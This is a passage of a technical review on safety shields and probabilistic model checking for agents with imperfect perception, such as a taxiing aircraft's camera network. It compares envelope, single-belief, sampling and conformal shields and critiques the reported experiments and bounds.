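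Collecting more images of the usual kind can even reduce safety in unusual conditions. Suppose the network makes a certain mistake in 10% of clear images and 15% of foggy ones, and the designers have only clear images. With 100 images, a typical interval for a single entry at α = 0.05 runs from 4.9% to 17.6%, which includes the foggy rate. With 1,000, it runs from 8.2% to 12.0%, which excludes the foggy rate. The larger dataset gives a better estimate of the clear rate, but it also makes the shield more permissive, which leaves the plane less protected in fog.

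The remedy is to collect foggy images and analyse them separately. If the network makes the mistake in 150 of 1,000 foggy images, their interval runs from about 12.8% to 17.4%, and a combined interval from 8.2% to 17.4% covers both kinds of weather. Pooling the images into one count would instead give a rate of 12.5%, which is too high for clear days and too low for foggy ones. Since the envelope update lets the rates change at every step, the combined interval also covers a plane that taxis in and out of the fog. The designers still have to anticipate fog, and the union bound has to cover twice as many intervals.

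### Differences inside a single state

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) study how to build conservative perception models, which don't make a system look safer than it is. They name two obstacles that remain even with a large validation dataset. The first is uncertainty in the fitted probabilities, which designers can address with confidence intervals, as Scarbro and Mangal do. The second is the mismatch between a discrete model and the real system, which Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues describe as difficult to account for.

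In the taxiway grid, for example, a distance band covers about 3 metres on average, and the network may not be equally accurate throughout. Suppose it makes a mistake in 2% of the images from one half of a band and 18% from the other, and the dataset contains 500 images of each half. The table records an error rate of 10%, with an interval from 8.2% to 12.0%. If a plane stays in the worse half as it taxis, the error rate is 18%, well above the interval, even though the weather, the camera and the network are unchanged.

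This also means that changing the controller can change a row. A new controller doesn't affect the error rate at an exact position, but it can affect where in the band the plane usually is. Finer bands would reduce the problem, but they would add states and leave fewer images for each.

### Errors that persist

A plane that stays in the half of a band where readings are less accurate is likely to get several wrong readings close together. Dirt on the lens or a misleading ground marking could have a stronger effect, producing the same wrong reading repeatedly. A single table and its intervals don't account for this, because both are calculated as if each reading were independent.

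Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in A or B and stays where it is. Its sensor is right 90% of the time in both positions, and the designers have correctly found that the accuracy lies between 0.85 and 0.95. The sensor reports A three times. The lowest belief in A that the envelope permits is

0.85³ / (0.85³ + 0.15³) = 0.994

If the errors are independent, the correct belief is 0.999 and lies inside the envelope. But suppose the cause of an error lasts for the whole run, so that a sensor that is wrong once is wrong every time. The second and third reports then add no information to the first, and the correct belief stays at 0.9, outside the envelope. A shield with β = 0.99 would allow an action that is safe only in A, and that action would be unsafe one time in ten instead of at most one time in a hundred.

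The next table includes a case between these extremes. On each reading after the first, the sensor has some chance of repeating its last result, right or wrong. Otherwise it produces a new result with 90% accuracy.

| | One report of A | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.970 to 0.997 | 0.994 to 0.9999 |
| Correct belief, no repetition | 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| Correct belief, 50% chance of repeating | 0.9 | 0.940 | 0.964 |
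| Correct belief, errors always repeat | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Even a small chance of repetition can cause a failure. In this example, a chance of about 11.5% is enough to put the correct belief below the envelope after three reports. Each further matching report narrows the envelope and raises its lower end, so the shield's estimate becomes more certain even though the evidence hardly improves.

If the designers photograph each position on many separate occasions, the network is wrong in about 10% of the pictures whether or not its errors persist during a run, so the labelled images don't reveal whether they do. The interval from 0.85 to 0.95 is correct for the network's accuracy on a single picture, but the safety proof also needs the accuracy to stay within that interval whatever has happened earlier in the run.

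Designers could widen the intervals until they meet this condition. With a 50% chance of repeating, the sensor's accuracy is 0.95 after a correct reading and 0.45 after a wrong one, so the bounds on accuracy would have to run from 0.45 to 0.95. The probability of the report A would then lie between 0.45 and 0.95 in A, and between 0.05 and 0.55 in B. The guarantee would be valid again, but in the worst case the sensor would be useless. Because the two intervals overlap, the lowest belief in A would fall from 0.5 to 0.45 after one report of A and to 0.40 after two.

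Widening the interval works badly when the cause of the errors makes a mistake almost certain, but better when the cause has a moderate effect, like the fog in the earlier example. If errors are independent once the weather is known, the error rate stays between 10% and 15% whatever has happened before, and the combined interval contains it.

Another option is to make the cause part of the state. Each position on the taxiway would become two states, one with a clean lens and one with a dirty lens, each with its own row of error rates. Repeated errors would then count as evidence of a dirty lens. This would roughly double the number of states and the number of linear programmes per observation. It would also require labelled images for both conditions and exact probabilities for how the lens gets dirty, which few designers could supply. A cruder solution is to update the belief only on pictures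 taken far enough apart for the cause to have passed.

To choose among these, designers need to know how often their network repeats its mistakes. To measure this, they would need labelled sequences from many separate runs, in which they could count how often one error follows another. Isolated images are not enough, and Scarbro and Mangal don't report the figure for TaxiNet.

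## Exhaustive offline analysis of agents with imperfect perception

Before the agent moves, designers can also use an error table to calculate how likely the whole system is to fail. They combine the agent's movements, the sensor's error rates and the controller in one finite model. A program called a model checker then computes the total probability of all runs that end in failure. Several of the studies below use PRISM, a popular model checker for probabilistic systems.

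### From an error table to a probability of failure

Păsăreanu and colleagues built such a model for TaxiNet. Its controller treats every report as true. If the plane appears to be on the centreline, the controller steers to correct any reported heading error. If the plane appears off to one side, the controller steers back towards the centre unless the plane already seems to point that way.

One can work out the first two moves by hand from their tables. The plane starts on the centreline, pointing straight. TaxiNet often misclassifies "straight" as "left", so the controller steers right with probability 0.266. It steers left with probability 0.121 and otherwise goes straight. After steering right, the plane is one band to the right and points right. TaxiNet is least accurate at this heading, and the controller steers right again with probability 0.037, which takes the plane past the permitted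 angle. The probability of this failure is 0.266 × 0.037, or 0.98%. The matching failure on the left has probability about 0.0005%.

A model checker repeats this step for every state. It stores one probability per state, so the work grows linearly with the number of moves, even though the number of possible runs grows exponentially. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second to evaluate a 30-step query on the taxiing model. Continuing the hand calculation to 20 moves gives a failure probability of just over a third, and nearly all the planes that leave the taxiway do so on the right.

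Simulation only estimates such numbers. To estimate a probability of 0.98% with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 runs, and a probability of one in a million takes about 100 million. Each simulated run also needs a particular controller. A model checker can instead find the worst outcome over every choice of allowed actions by working backwards from the end. Let Fₖ(s) be the highest probability of failing within k moves from state s. It is 1 in a failure state, F₀(s) is 0 everywhere else, and for longer runs

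Fₖ(s) = the largest value, over allowed actions a, of Σ T(s, a, s′) · Fₖ₋₁(s′)

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard. They looked for patterns in TaxiNet's internal values that accompanied errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If a new image produces such a pattern, the system discards the image and takes another, up to ten times. The guard accepted 82% of the images, and on those TaxiNet's accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for distance. By the same hand calculation, the guard lowers the 20-move failure probability to just under a fifth.

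In the model, the chance that the guard rejects ten pictures in a row is about 3 in 100 million, but glare that lasted through all ten could make it far higher.

These probabilities are calculated as if the error rates were exact. To allow for the limited number of images, the researchers used FACT, a tool that turns counts into a confidence interval for the probability of failure. It could not analyze more than four steps within a two-hour limit, even after they removed every mistake that never occurred in the data. In one smaller test, keeping those mistakes raised the computing time from 6 to 141 seconds and barely changed the interval, but a rare mistake is unlikely to affect the result in only three or four steps.

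### The conformal shield

Scarbro and colleagues used model checking to build a shield and then to test it. They start with a perfect-perception shield. For each state s and action a, PRISM computes risk(s, a), the probability of failing within n steps after the action if the agent sees its true state from then on and acts as safely as possible. With a shield level v, such as 0.9, the list of allowed actions is

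Ω(s) = every action a with risk(s, a) ≤ 1 − v

The agent cannot see s, so it uses the set B of states that conformal prediction returns. The shield allows an action only if it is in Ω(s) for every s in B. If B contains "centreline, pointing left" and "centreline, pointing right", the shield allows only going straight. If B contains the same two headings in the outermost left band, the shield allows no action and the agent is stuck.

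The set B depends only on the latest image, unlike a belief, and all its states have equal weight, as in a belief support.

#### What they proved, and for whom

For an agent with perfect perception, they proved that

Pr[no failure for H steps] ≥ vᴴ

An allowed action has a probability of at least v of leading to a state that has not failed. If the agent never gets stuck, that state also has an allowed action, so the probability of surviving n steps is at least vⁿ. This bound cannot be improved in general, because an agent whose only action always fails with probability 1 − v meets it exactly. Like the bound for envelope shields, it falls quickly as the number of steps grows. With v at 0.9, it guarantees only a 4% chance of surviving 30 steps.

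The look-ahead n affects whether the agent gets stuck, although it does not appear in the bound. Suppose a corridor with no way back ends at a cliff seven moves away, and n is 5. The shield allows the first move, which leaves the cliff six moves away, but blocks the second, which would bring the cliff within range, so the agent is stuck. Scarbro and colleagues showed that there is no general limit on the probability of getting stuck, so their theorem has to assume that the agent doesn't get stuck.

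For imperfect perception, the researchers wanted to prove the more modest claim that a single action's risk is at most 1 − v with probability at least equal to the coverage. They could not, because the shield changes which images the agent sees, so the calibration images no longer represent them. They propose alternating between building a shield and collecting new images with it, but have not shown that this would restore the guarantee. Even then, the claim would be optimistic, because the risk calculation assumes perfect perception after the current action. They leave a guarantee for whole runs to future work.

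#### The taxiing study

They measured safety in a model in place of the proof. They placed a simulated wheeled robot at random positions on a simulated taxiway and collected 5,500 camera images. They used 60% of the images to train a neural network to recognise the 15 states, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. For each true state, they measured how often each set B occurred in the test images, and used these frequencies in the model instead of the camera and network.

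The analysis covered coverage levels of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995, shield levels of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and runs of 1 to 30 steps. PRISM computed the probabilities of failure, getting stuck and success for agents that chose the worst allowed action, a random one or the safest one. This took between 0.2 and 1.5 seconds for the 30-step runs.

| Change | Failure | Stuck | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer runs | Rises | Rises | Falls |
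| Higher coverage | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Higher shield level | Falls | Rises, but only slightly at 0.95 coverage | Falls where the agent often gets stuck |

The baseline agent treated the network's single best guess as the true state and looked it up in the perfect-perception shield. It never got stuck, because that shield allowed at least one action in every state. The conformal shield generally failed less often than the baseline. At 0.95 coverage it also succeeded more often, but at 0.99 and 0.995 it succeeded less often because it was so likely to get stuck. Much of the drop in failures at high coverage therefore comes from runs that stopped early, so a low failure rate alone doesn't show that the shield chose better actions.

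The look-ahead in these experiments was five steps, which may mean a single move. The published PRISM model divides each move into five steps: two for perception and one each for choosing the action, executing it and updating the position. Each command in that model goes wrong one time in ten. A plane that points left in the outermost left band therefore fails with probability 0.1 even if it steers right, since both wrong outcomes are failures. A shield level of 0.9 allows a failure probability of at most 0.1, so any risk from a second move would have left that state with no allowed action.

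The worst-case results are also worse than any real controller could produce, because PRISM chooses the worst action using the true state, which the controller doesn't know. Suppose the set is {A, B} and the two states are equally likely. One allowed action fails with probability 0.3 in A and never in B, and the other fails with probability 0.3 in B and never in A. A controller that sees only the set fails with probability 0.15 whichever action it takes, but PRISM reports 0.3. The worst-case figures are therefore upper limits on the failure probability in the model.

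A more serious weakness is that there were only 825 test images, or about 55 per state if they were evenly spread. At 0.995 coverage, the set should miss the true state in about four images, so most states would show no misses and the model would assign them a miss probability of zero. Yet with no misses in 55 images, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the miss rate still reaches 6.5%. PRISM's answer is exact for the table it receives, but at the highest coverage the miss probabilities in that table, which matter most for safety, are estimated from only a handful of misses.

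### When the model no longer fits

More images would fix that weakness only for the conditions in which they were taken. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* prints parts of TaxiNet's error tables for bright and dark images. For a plane on the centreline pointing straight, counting only the four reports that the excerpts list, TaxiNet was right in 964 of 1,056 bright images (91%) and 499 of 1,147 dark ones (44%). With the controller described above, each of the listed errors makes the plane turn off a correct course, which would happen on about 9% of moves in bright light and 56% in the dark. A model checker using the bright table would compute the wrong failure probability for a dark taxiway, however precise the calculation, and its output would not reveal the problem.

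*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds a check for this. The method first replaces each estimated error rate with a Clopper–Pearson interval, then uses PRISM to find the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow. The result is a nested guarantee like Scarbro and Mangal's. The model needs no beliefs because the controller acts only on the latest estimate.

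In their first test, a simulated agent heads for a target whose position it can only estimate. They divided the area into 576 square tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. From the usual starting point, PRISM gave a lower bound of 0.69 on the probability of success, whereas the agent succeeded in essentially every simulated run. Some of this gap comes from the tiles, because the bound must hold for the worst position within each one. With tiles twice as wide, the bound was just 0.036. A separate comparison of tile sizes lists 0.9998 for the original tiles but doesn't give a starting point, so it is hard to say how large the gap is.

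The stated data confidence of 95% also seems too high. As written, their algorithm divides the permitted 5% chance of a miss among the possible estimates in one tile, but not among the 576 tiles, so the union bound gives no positive confidence for the whole table. Like the FACT analysis, the algorithm also leaves out unseen mistakes, because it computes intervals only for estimates that occur in the data.

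To check the model in a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect labelled runs there. For each tile, they start from a uniform prior over the error rates, update it with the new counts and compute the probability that the new rates lie inside the old intervals. They then take the median over all tiles. In four tests with an unchanged environment, the median was between 0.65 and 0.78. The median was 0 in ten environments with a strongly biased sensor, where the agent's success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%.

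These were easy cases, since the researchers left out smaller shifts they could not clearly classify. The median also stays high when the model fits well in most tiles but badly in the few next to a barrier, so the agent may still crash even when the median is high. Using the lowest value over all tiles would avoid this, but the researchers found it too sensitive to tiles with little data.

### How wrong the table can be before a policy fails

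Designers may have no good estimate of how much a sensor will change. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) therefore start from the policy and look for the largest δ such that its expected reward stays above a set limit under every perception model whose observation probabilities are within δ of the original ones.

A larger δ permits every model that a smaller one does, so the worst-case reward cannot rise as δ grows. The algorithm can therefore search for δ by bisection, halving the remaining range after each test. Suppose an agent takes three independent readings of its position, A or B, and goes with the majority. If the sensor is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 0.972 at p = 0.9. The designers require this probability to be at least 0.9. The worst case is 0.939 at δ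 = 0.05, which passes, and 0.896 at δ = 0.1, which fails. The next test, at δ = 0.075, gives 0.919, and further steps converge on a δ of about 0.096.

Designers can use this tolerance to check whether they have enough data. If the sensor made 10 errors in 100 images of each position, the upper end of the interval for each error rate is 17.6%, which is 7.6 percentage points above the estimate. The policy can tolerate 9.6 points, so 100 images per position are enough, with a data confidence of 0.90 for the two positions together.

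Real policies also depend on what the agent has seen, which makes exhaustive analysis much harder. With 16 possible reports, a 20-step run has about 10²⁴ possible sequences of reports, and each can produce a different belief. Kraske and colleagues avoid this by requiring the policy to be a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory states and moves between them as reports arrive. Combining the controller's memory with the state of the world gives an ordinary finite model.

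They solve the problem both for a sensor with fixed error rates and for one whose rates may depend on the history, the two assumptions that Bovy and colleagues compared. When the rates may change, they prove that the worst-case error rates need to depend only on the controller's current memory state. The computing time is then polynomial in the size of the problem, whereas for fixed rates it can be exponential. Their programs handled problems with tens of thousands of states. The proofs that the answer is safe assume that the policy's reward is calculated exactly, but the programs use close approximations.

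### Certificates that avoid listing beliefs

Ahmadi, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates*, work with the beliefs directly and need neither a grid nor a list of histories. Their method looks for a function B(t, b) of time and belief, called a barrier certificate, with these properties:

- B is negative for every possible starting belief.
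- B is positive for every unsafe belief at the final time.
- B never increases when the agent updates its belief, whatever the action, the report and the permitted probabilities.

If such a function exists, its value stays below zero throughout any run that starts with it below zero, so the run can't end in an unsafe belief. To find one, a computer searches among polynomials and proves each inequality by writing an expression as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. Polynomials of higher degree can follow the boundary between safe and unsafe beliefs more closely but take more computation. If the search finds nothing, the system may still be safe.

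They tested the method on a simulated Mars rover that uses an unreliable sensor to judge whether each of two rocks is worth sampling. They computed a lower bound on the probability assigned to the correct rock types and compared it with worst-case values from PRISM and a similar program, Storm.

| Quantity | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Model checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rocks, 10 steps | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
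| Both rocks, 20 steps | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| First rock, second policy, 10 steps | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Second rock, second policy, 20 steps | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Every bound is below the value from the model checkers, as it should be, and the bounds from cubic polynomials are 4 to 11 percentage points below it. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the third property, which must hold for every possible report. A run of wrong readings would lower the rover's belief in the correct types, so a bound that covered every sequence of reports could hardly be as high as 0.57. The figures probably describe an average over the reports.

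Neither approach applies directly to an envelope shield. The shield's memory is a set of beliefs with continuously varying bounds, so the shield is not a finite-state controller, and a barrier certificate would have to track the whole set instead of a single belief. Scarbro and Mangal tested their shields by simulating runs.

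## What happened in simulated runs

After any given history, an envelope shield blocks at least as many actions as a single-belief shield. Simulations can show how many failures any extra blocking prevents and how many good runs it stops. Scarbro and Mangal ran five shields with the same trained controller on four problems and counted the runs that failed, got stuck or ended safely.

### The four problems and the five shields

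| Problem | What the agent must do | States | Observations | Steps per run | Source of the error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Stay on the taxiway | 16 | 16 | 20 | Real test images |
| Obstacle | Avoid obstacles on a 7 × 7 grid | 50 | 3 | 25 | Invented for the test |
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | 82 | 82 | 15 | A network trained for the test |
| Refuel | Avoid obstacles on a 7 × 7 grid without running out of fuel | 344 | 29 | 30 | Invented for the test |

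The original version of Refuel was so easy for a trained controller that a shield could do little to improve the results. Scarbro and Mangal therefore removed the observations that directly showed whether the agent had crashed and whether it had any fuel left.

The controller for each problem is a neural network that learned by trial and error in the simulator, without a shield. It chooses each action based on the last ten observations and actions. During training, it received a reward of 0.1 for each step it survived, 10 for finishing a run, and -10 for a failure. If the shield blocks the action the controller chose, the program picks one of the allowed actions at random.

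The five shields are the envelope shield, the single-belief shield, the forward-sampling shield, a memoryless shield and the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues. The forward-sampling shield tests actions against up to 500 sampled beliefs. The memoryless shield calculates a new belief from the latest observation alone, as if all states had been equally likely beforehand. All except the support-based shield use a threshold β. Scarbro and Mangal tried nine values of β from 0.50 to 0.95, with 200 runs for each combination of shield, threshold and type of error rates.

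The program set the perception error rates in two ways. In the random condition, it drew a new perception model from within the interval bounds for each run. In the adversarial condition, it searched within the bounds for a perception model that caused many failures, then used that model in every run.

The next table shows each shield at the threshold that gave the fewest failures with random error rates. Each cell lists the percentages of runs that failed, that got stuck and that ended safely.

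| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | Too slow | Too slow |
| Forward sampling | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 |
| Memoryless | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 |
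| Support-based | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | Too many supports |

The ranking changes at the thresholds that gave the most safe runs:

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 20.5 / 48.5 / 31 | Too slow |
| Forward sampling | 39 / 1 / 60 | 21.5 / 46 / 32.5 | 0.5 / 81 / 18.5 |
| Single belief | 36 / 1 / 63 | 30 / 28 / 42 | 0.5 / 37.5 / 62 |
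| Memoryless | 64 / 0 / 36 | 12.5 / 78 / 9.5 | 3 / 0 / 97 |

These figures come from the tables in Scarbro and Mangal's appendix. The appendix text gives different values in places, such as 3% failed and 85% stuck for the envelope on Obstacle. A table in the main paper has the same 5.5% and 80.5% shown here.

### TaxiNet: fewer failures, but more stuck runs

With random error rates and both shields at their best settings, the envelope's failure rate was 10 percentage points lower than the single belief's. With 200 runs each, the 95% intervals are 20–32% for the envelope and 29–43% for the single belief. These overlap slightly, but if the two shields had the same true failure rate, a gap this large would appear in about 3% of such comparisons.

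This calculation assumes that the thresholds were fixed in advance, but Scarbro and Mangal picked each shield's best threshold from the same runs that they report, which favours thresholds that did well by chance. The envelope failed in 25.5% of runs at β = 0.90 but in 34% at the stricter threshold of 0.95, only slightly below the single belief's 35.5% at that threshold. A stricter threshold can raise the failure rate because the random replacement for a blocked action may take the agent somewhere worse, but the 25.5% may also have been partly luck.

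A fairer comparison uses the same thresholds for both shields and includes all the runs available at those thresholds:

| Error rates and threshold | Envelope: failed / stuck | Single belief: failed / stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Random, β = 0.90 | 25.5 / 21.5 | 36 / 1 |
| Random, β = 0.95 | 34 / 26.5 | 35.5 / 15.5 |
| Adversarial, β = 0.90 | 33.5 / 20 | 38.5 / 1.5 |
| Adversarial, β = 0.95 | 27 / 34.5 | 37.5 / 14 |
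| Average | 30 / 25.6 | 36.9 / 8 |

The paper does not report the averages given here. On average, the envelope shield had about 7 fewer failures per 100 runs, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 12 if all the runs are independent. The advantage is therefore probably real but smaller than in the headline figures. However, the envelope shield also got stuck much more often, with about 18 more stuck runs and 11 fewer safe ones per 100.

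Whether the envelope is worth using depends on how bad a failure is. If a safe run is worth 1, a stuck run 0 and a failure −c, then on these averages the envelope does better than the single belief once c exceeds about 1.6. But at that point both shields have a negative value, so leaving the plane parked would be better. In the runs with random error rates and β = 0.90 alone, the envelope is the best of the three options when c is between about 1 and 2. The harm from a plane leaving the taxiway is surely far more than twice the value of one completed trip, so both shields would need much lower failure rates to be useful on this problem.

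The memoryless and support-based shields have low failure rates on TaxiNet only because they stop nearly every run. The support-based shield has no winning support because the imprecise camera leaves too many positions possible. It should block every action from the start, yet 9% of its runs failed. Scarbro and Mangal don't explain this. The program may draw the starting state at random from all 16 states, including the failure state, in which case about 6% of runs would have failed before the shield could act. On Obstacle, the same rule would give 2%, and the two shields that block almost everything there failed in 1% to 2% of runs. If this guess is right, every shield's failure rate on TaxiNet includes about 6 percentage points that no shield could have prevented.

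### Obstacle: when three observations cover fifty states

On Obstacle, each observation is consistent with many positions, and an action that is safe in one may cause a collision in another. The latest observation is therefore almost useless by itself, so the agent must use the history to work out where it is.

The case for the envelope is clearer here. Both shields failed least often at β = 0.95, so the comparison uses the same threshold for each. The 95% intervals for their failure rates, 3–10% for the envelope shield and 11–22% for the single-belief shield, don't overlap. With adversarial error rates, the difference was smaller (7.5% against 12%) and could easily be due to chance. The envelope shield got stuck in about 80% of runs in both conditions, while the single-belief shield got stuck in a little over half.

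A designer could also make a single-belief shield more cautious by raising its threshold. The single belief at β = 0.95 had 16% failures and 31.5% safe runs, while the envelope at β = 0.80 had 20.5% failures and 31% safe runs, so the two shields offered almost the same compromise at different thresholds. Scarbro and Mangal didn't test thresholds above 0.95, so their results don't show whether a single belief at 0.98 or 0.99 would match the envelope's 5.5% failure rate.

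A higher threshold requires more certainty everywhere, whereas an envelope is wide only where the designers know little about the sensor or where errors have added up. The envelope could therefore block risky actions while allowing others that a very strict threshold would block. The TaxiNet results slightly support this. With random error rates, the envelope at β = 0.90 had fewer failures and more safe runs than the single belief at β = 0.95. With adversarial error rates, the envelope at the same settings had fewer failures (33.5% against 37.5%) but also fewer safe runs (46.5% against 48.5%).

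### CartPole and Refuel

CartPole has one observation for each state, and a single reading still nearly identifies the state even though Scarbro and Mangal deliberately made the sensor worse. The four shields that could run on CartPole had failure rates of 0.5% to 3%, and no runs got stuck. On a problem like this, a memoryless shield does as well as one that tracks a belief. The envelope shield was too slow to run with 82 states, but it could hardly have improved on these results.

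Refuel has 344 states, and the agent cannot observe the most important information, so it must infer its fuel level and its distance from danger. Neither the envelope shield nor the support-based shield could run on it. The single-belief shield had no failures at β = 0.90 but got stuck in 84% of runs. Forward sampling was far more cautious and got stuck in every run at its lowest-failure setting.

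The memoryless shield at β = 0.50 completed 97% of Refuel runs, with 3% failures and no stuck runs. At that threshold, an action needs only an even chance of being acceptable, so the shield presumably blocks very little. Its success suggests that the controller was already good at this problem, even without the observations that Scarbro and Mangal removed. When the controller is already good, a shield that blocks many actions can do more harm than good, unless a failure is very serious.

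### The proved bound and the observed failures

Scarbro and Mangal also compared the envelope shield's results with the safety bound from their second theorem, which is βᴴ for a run of H steps in these problems. The table below gives their figures for random error rates. The last column, which is not in their table, leaves out the stuck runs.

| Problem and threshold | Proved bound | Runs without failure | Runs that ended safely |
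|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, β = 0.85 | 0.039 | 0.565 | 0.445 |
| TaxiNet, β = 0.90 | 0.122 | 0.745 | 0.53 |
| TaxiNet, β = 0.95 | 0.358 | 0.66 | 0.395 |
| Obstacle, β = 0.85 | 0.017 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Obstacle, β = 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Obstacle, β = 0.95 | 0.277 | 0.94 | 0.14 |

The share of runs without failure is well above the bound in every row, as expected for such a pessimistic bound. On TaxiNet with β = 0.95, the share is 0.66 over 20 steps, which corresponds to a failure risk of about 2% per step, compared with the permitted 5%.

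The size of the margin depends on counting stuck runs as safe. If we count only the runs that reached the end, the margin on TaxiNet at β = 0.95 falls from 0.30 to about 0.04, and the result on Obstacle is below the bound. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover stuck runs, but the margin is reassuring only if the agent can stop safely at any point.

### How loose the envelope was

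Scarbro and Mangal measured how much the envelope exaggerates the danger by comparing it with sampled beliefs on 200 TaxiNet runs. For each action, they subtracted the lowest score over the envelope from the lowest score among the sampled beliefs. The true lowest score lies between these two scores.

The average difference was 0.0475 when the sampler could change the error rates at every step, as the envelope update assumes. It rose to 0.0626 when the sampler kept the same error rates throughout each run. About a quarter of the second figure therefore comes from guarding against a sensor that changes during the run. A difference of 0.05 can change whether the shield allows an action. With β at 0.90, for example, the shield would block an action whose true lowest score was 0.93 if the lowest score computed from the envelope was 0.88.

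Some differences were much larger. The paper also reports figures aggregated over each run, with a median of 0.357 and a 90th percentile of 0.980 for the sampler with changing rates. It doesn't define them precisely, but they are probably the largest difference in each run. If so, at least one action in a typical run had a much higher estimated risk under the envelope shield than under the sampling shield, and in one run in ten, an action was almost certainly acceptable under the sampled beliefs but almost certainly unacceptable under some belief in the envelope.

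This measurement can't show which of the two was closer to the truth. Random sampling is bad at finding the worst combination of error rates, so much of the difference may come from the sampling. McCormick's inequalities lose nothing when each error rate has its own interval, so any real looseness must come from the box template. Scarbro and Mangal could have separated the two causes by computing the exact worst score for these 20-step runs with one linear programme for the whole history.

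### Running times

On TaxiNet, one decision took an average of 9.4 microseconds with the single belief, 21.2 milliseconds with forward sampling and 83.1 milliseconds with the envelope. The envelope took almost 9,000 times as long as the single belief and about four times as long as forward sampling. These times include updating the beliefs and testing the actions, but not running the controller.

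At 83 milliseconds per decision, the shield can make about 12 decisions per second, which may be enough for a slowly taxiing plane. But Scarbro and Mangal used a server processor, and an aircraft's onboard computer would probably be slower. Decision time also rises steeply with the number of states. On Refuel, forward sampling took 383.9 milliseconds per decision, while the single belief still took less than one millisecond.

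Forward sampling looks like a good compromise on the two problems where both methods could run. On TaxiNet at β = 0.95, averaged over random and adversarial error rates, both shields failed in 30.5% of runs, but forward sampling got stuck less often than the envelope (24% against 30.5%). On Obstacle, forward sampling failed slightly more often than the envelope (8.5% against 6.5%). But only the envelope comes with a proof, and two problems are too few to show that sampling will be nearly as safe elsewhere.

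### Weaknesses in the design

The adversarial error rates were probably not close to the worst possible. A TaxiNet perception model has 256 entries, and the search tried 10 candidate models in each of 10 rounds. It scored each candidate on only five runs, so a model with a true failure rate of 30% could easily have a measured rate anywhere from 0% to 60%. Averaged over the three thresholds in the bound comparison, the envelope shield failed in 32% of TaxiNet runs with adversarial rates and 34% with random ones. The search therefore found no error rates clearly worse for the envelope than random ones, and these results are weak evidence about worst-case behaviour.

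Scarbro and Mangal also tuned the adversarial rates against the envelope shield where it could run, and reused those rates for the other shields. This puts the envelope shield at a disadvantage, because a search directed at the single-belief shield might have found rates that made that shield fail much more often.

Their tables don't include the controller without a shield, so we can't tell how many failures any of the shields prevented. On CartPole, the controller might have done just as well alone. A rough comparison is possible for TaxiNet. By the earlier hand calculation, the simple controller of Păsăreanu and colleagues, which treats every report as correct, leaves the taxiway in just over a third of 20-move runs. That is close to the single-belief shield's 36%, although the two models may differ in their starting positions and movements.

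Each problem also had only one trained controller. The 200 runs show how much that controller's results vary by chance, but another network trained in the same way might make different mistakes and depend on the shield to a different degree. A shield that chose the allowed action with the highest score, or the controller's second choice, instead of choosing randomly among allowed actions might also have fewer failures at the same threshold.

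Another TaxiNet experiment varied α, which sets the width of the intervals, from 0.01 to 0.30. The threshold β had a much larger effect than α. At β = 0.90 with adversarial rates, the lowest failure rate over the eight values of α was 27% for the envelope, 28.5% for forward sampling and 29.5% for the single belief. The gap between the envelope and the single belief narrowed to 2.5 points. However, the envelope still got stuck in 19.5% of runs, compared with 0.5% for the single belief.

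These are again the best results from several sets of runs. If α made no difference, the lowest of eight failure rates would still be about 5 points below the true rate by luck. The main experiment, with α = 0.05, gave 33.5% for the envelope and 38.5% for the single belief at the same threshold. The true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 points, and several thousand runs at thresholds fixed in advance would determine it. These runs would not take long, because a 20-step envelope run takes under two seconds and a single-belief run takes very little computing time.

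### Comparison with the conformal shield

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the earlier conformal shield, which allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state of a prediction set. For this comparison, they replaced the TaxiNet error rates with those of the conformal study's network, which was trained on simulated camera images. The results with random error rates were as follows.

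| Shield and setting | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 0.995 coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 0.95 coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Envelope, β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Forward sampling, β = 0.70 | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| Single belief, β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

The conformal shield stopped most runs at one setting and let most of them fail at the other, although the two settings differ by only 4.5 points of coverage. Adding one state to the prediction set can rule out every action, whereas a belief can give that state a small probability.

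Here the envelope had far fewer failures than the single belief, but also fewer safe runs. According to the paper's text, the conformal shield at its most permissive setting had more safe runs than both the envelope and forward sampling, but the table shows that it did not have more than forward sampling.

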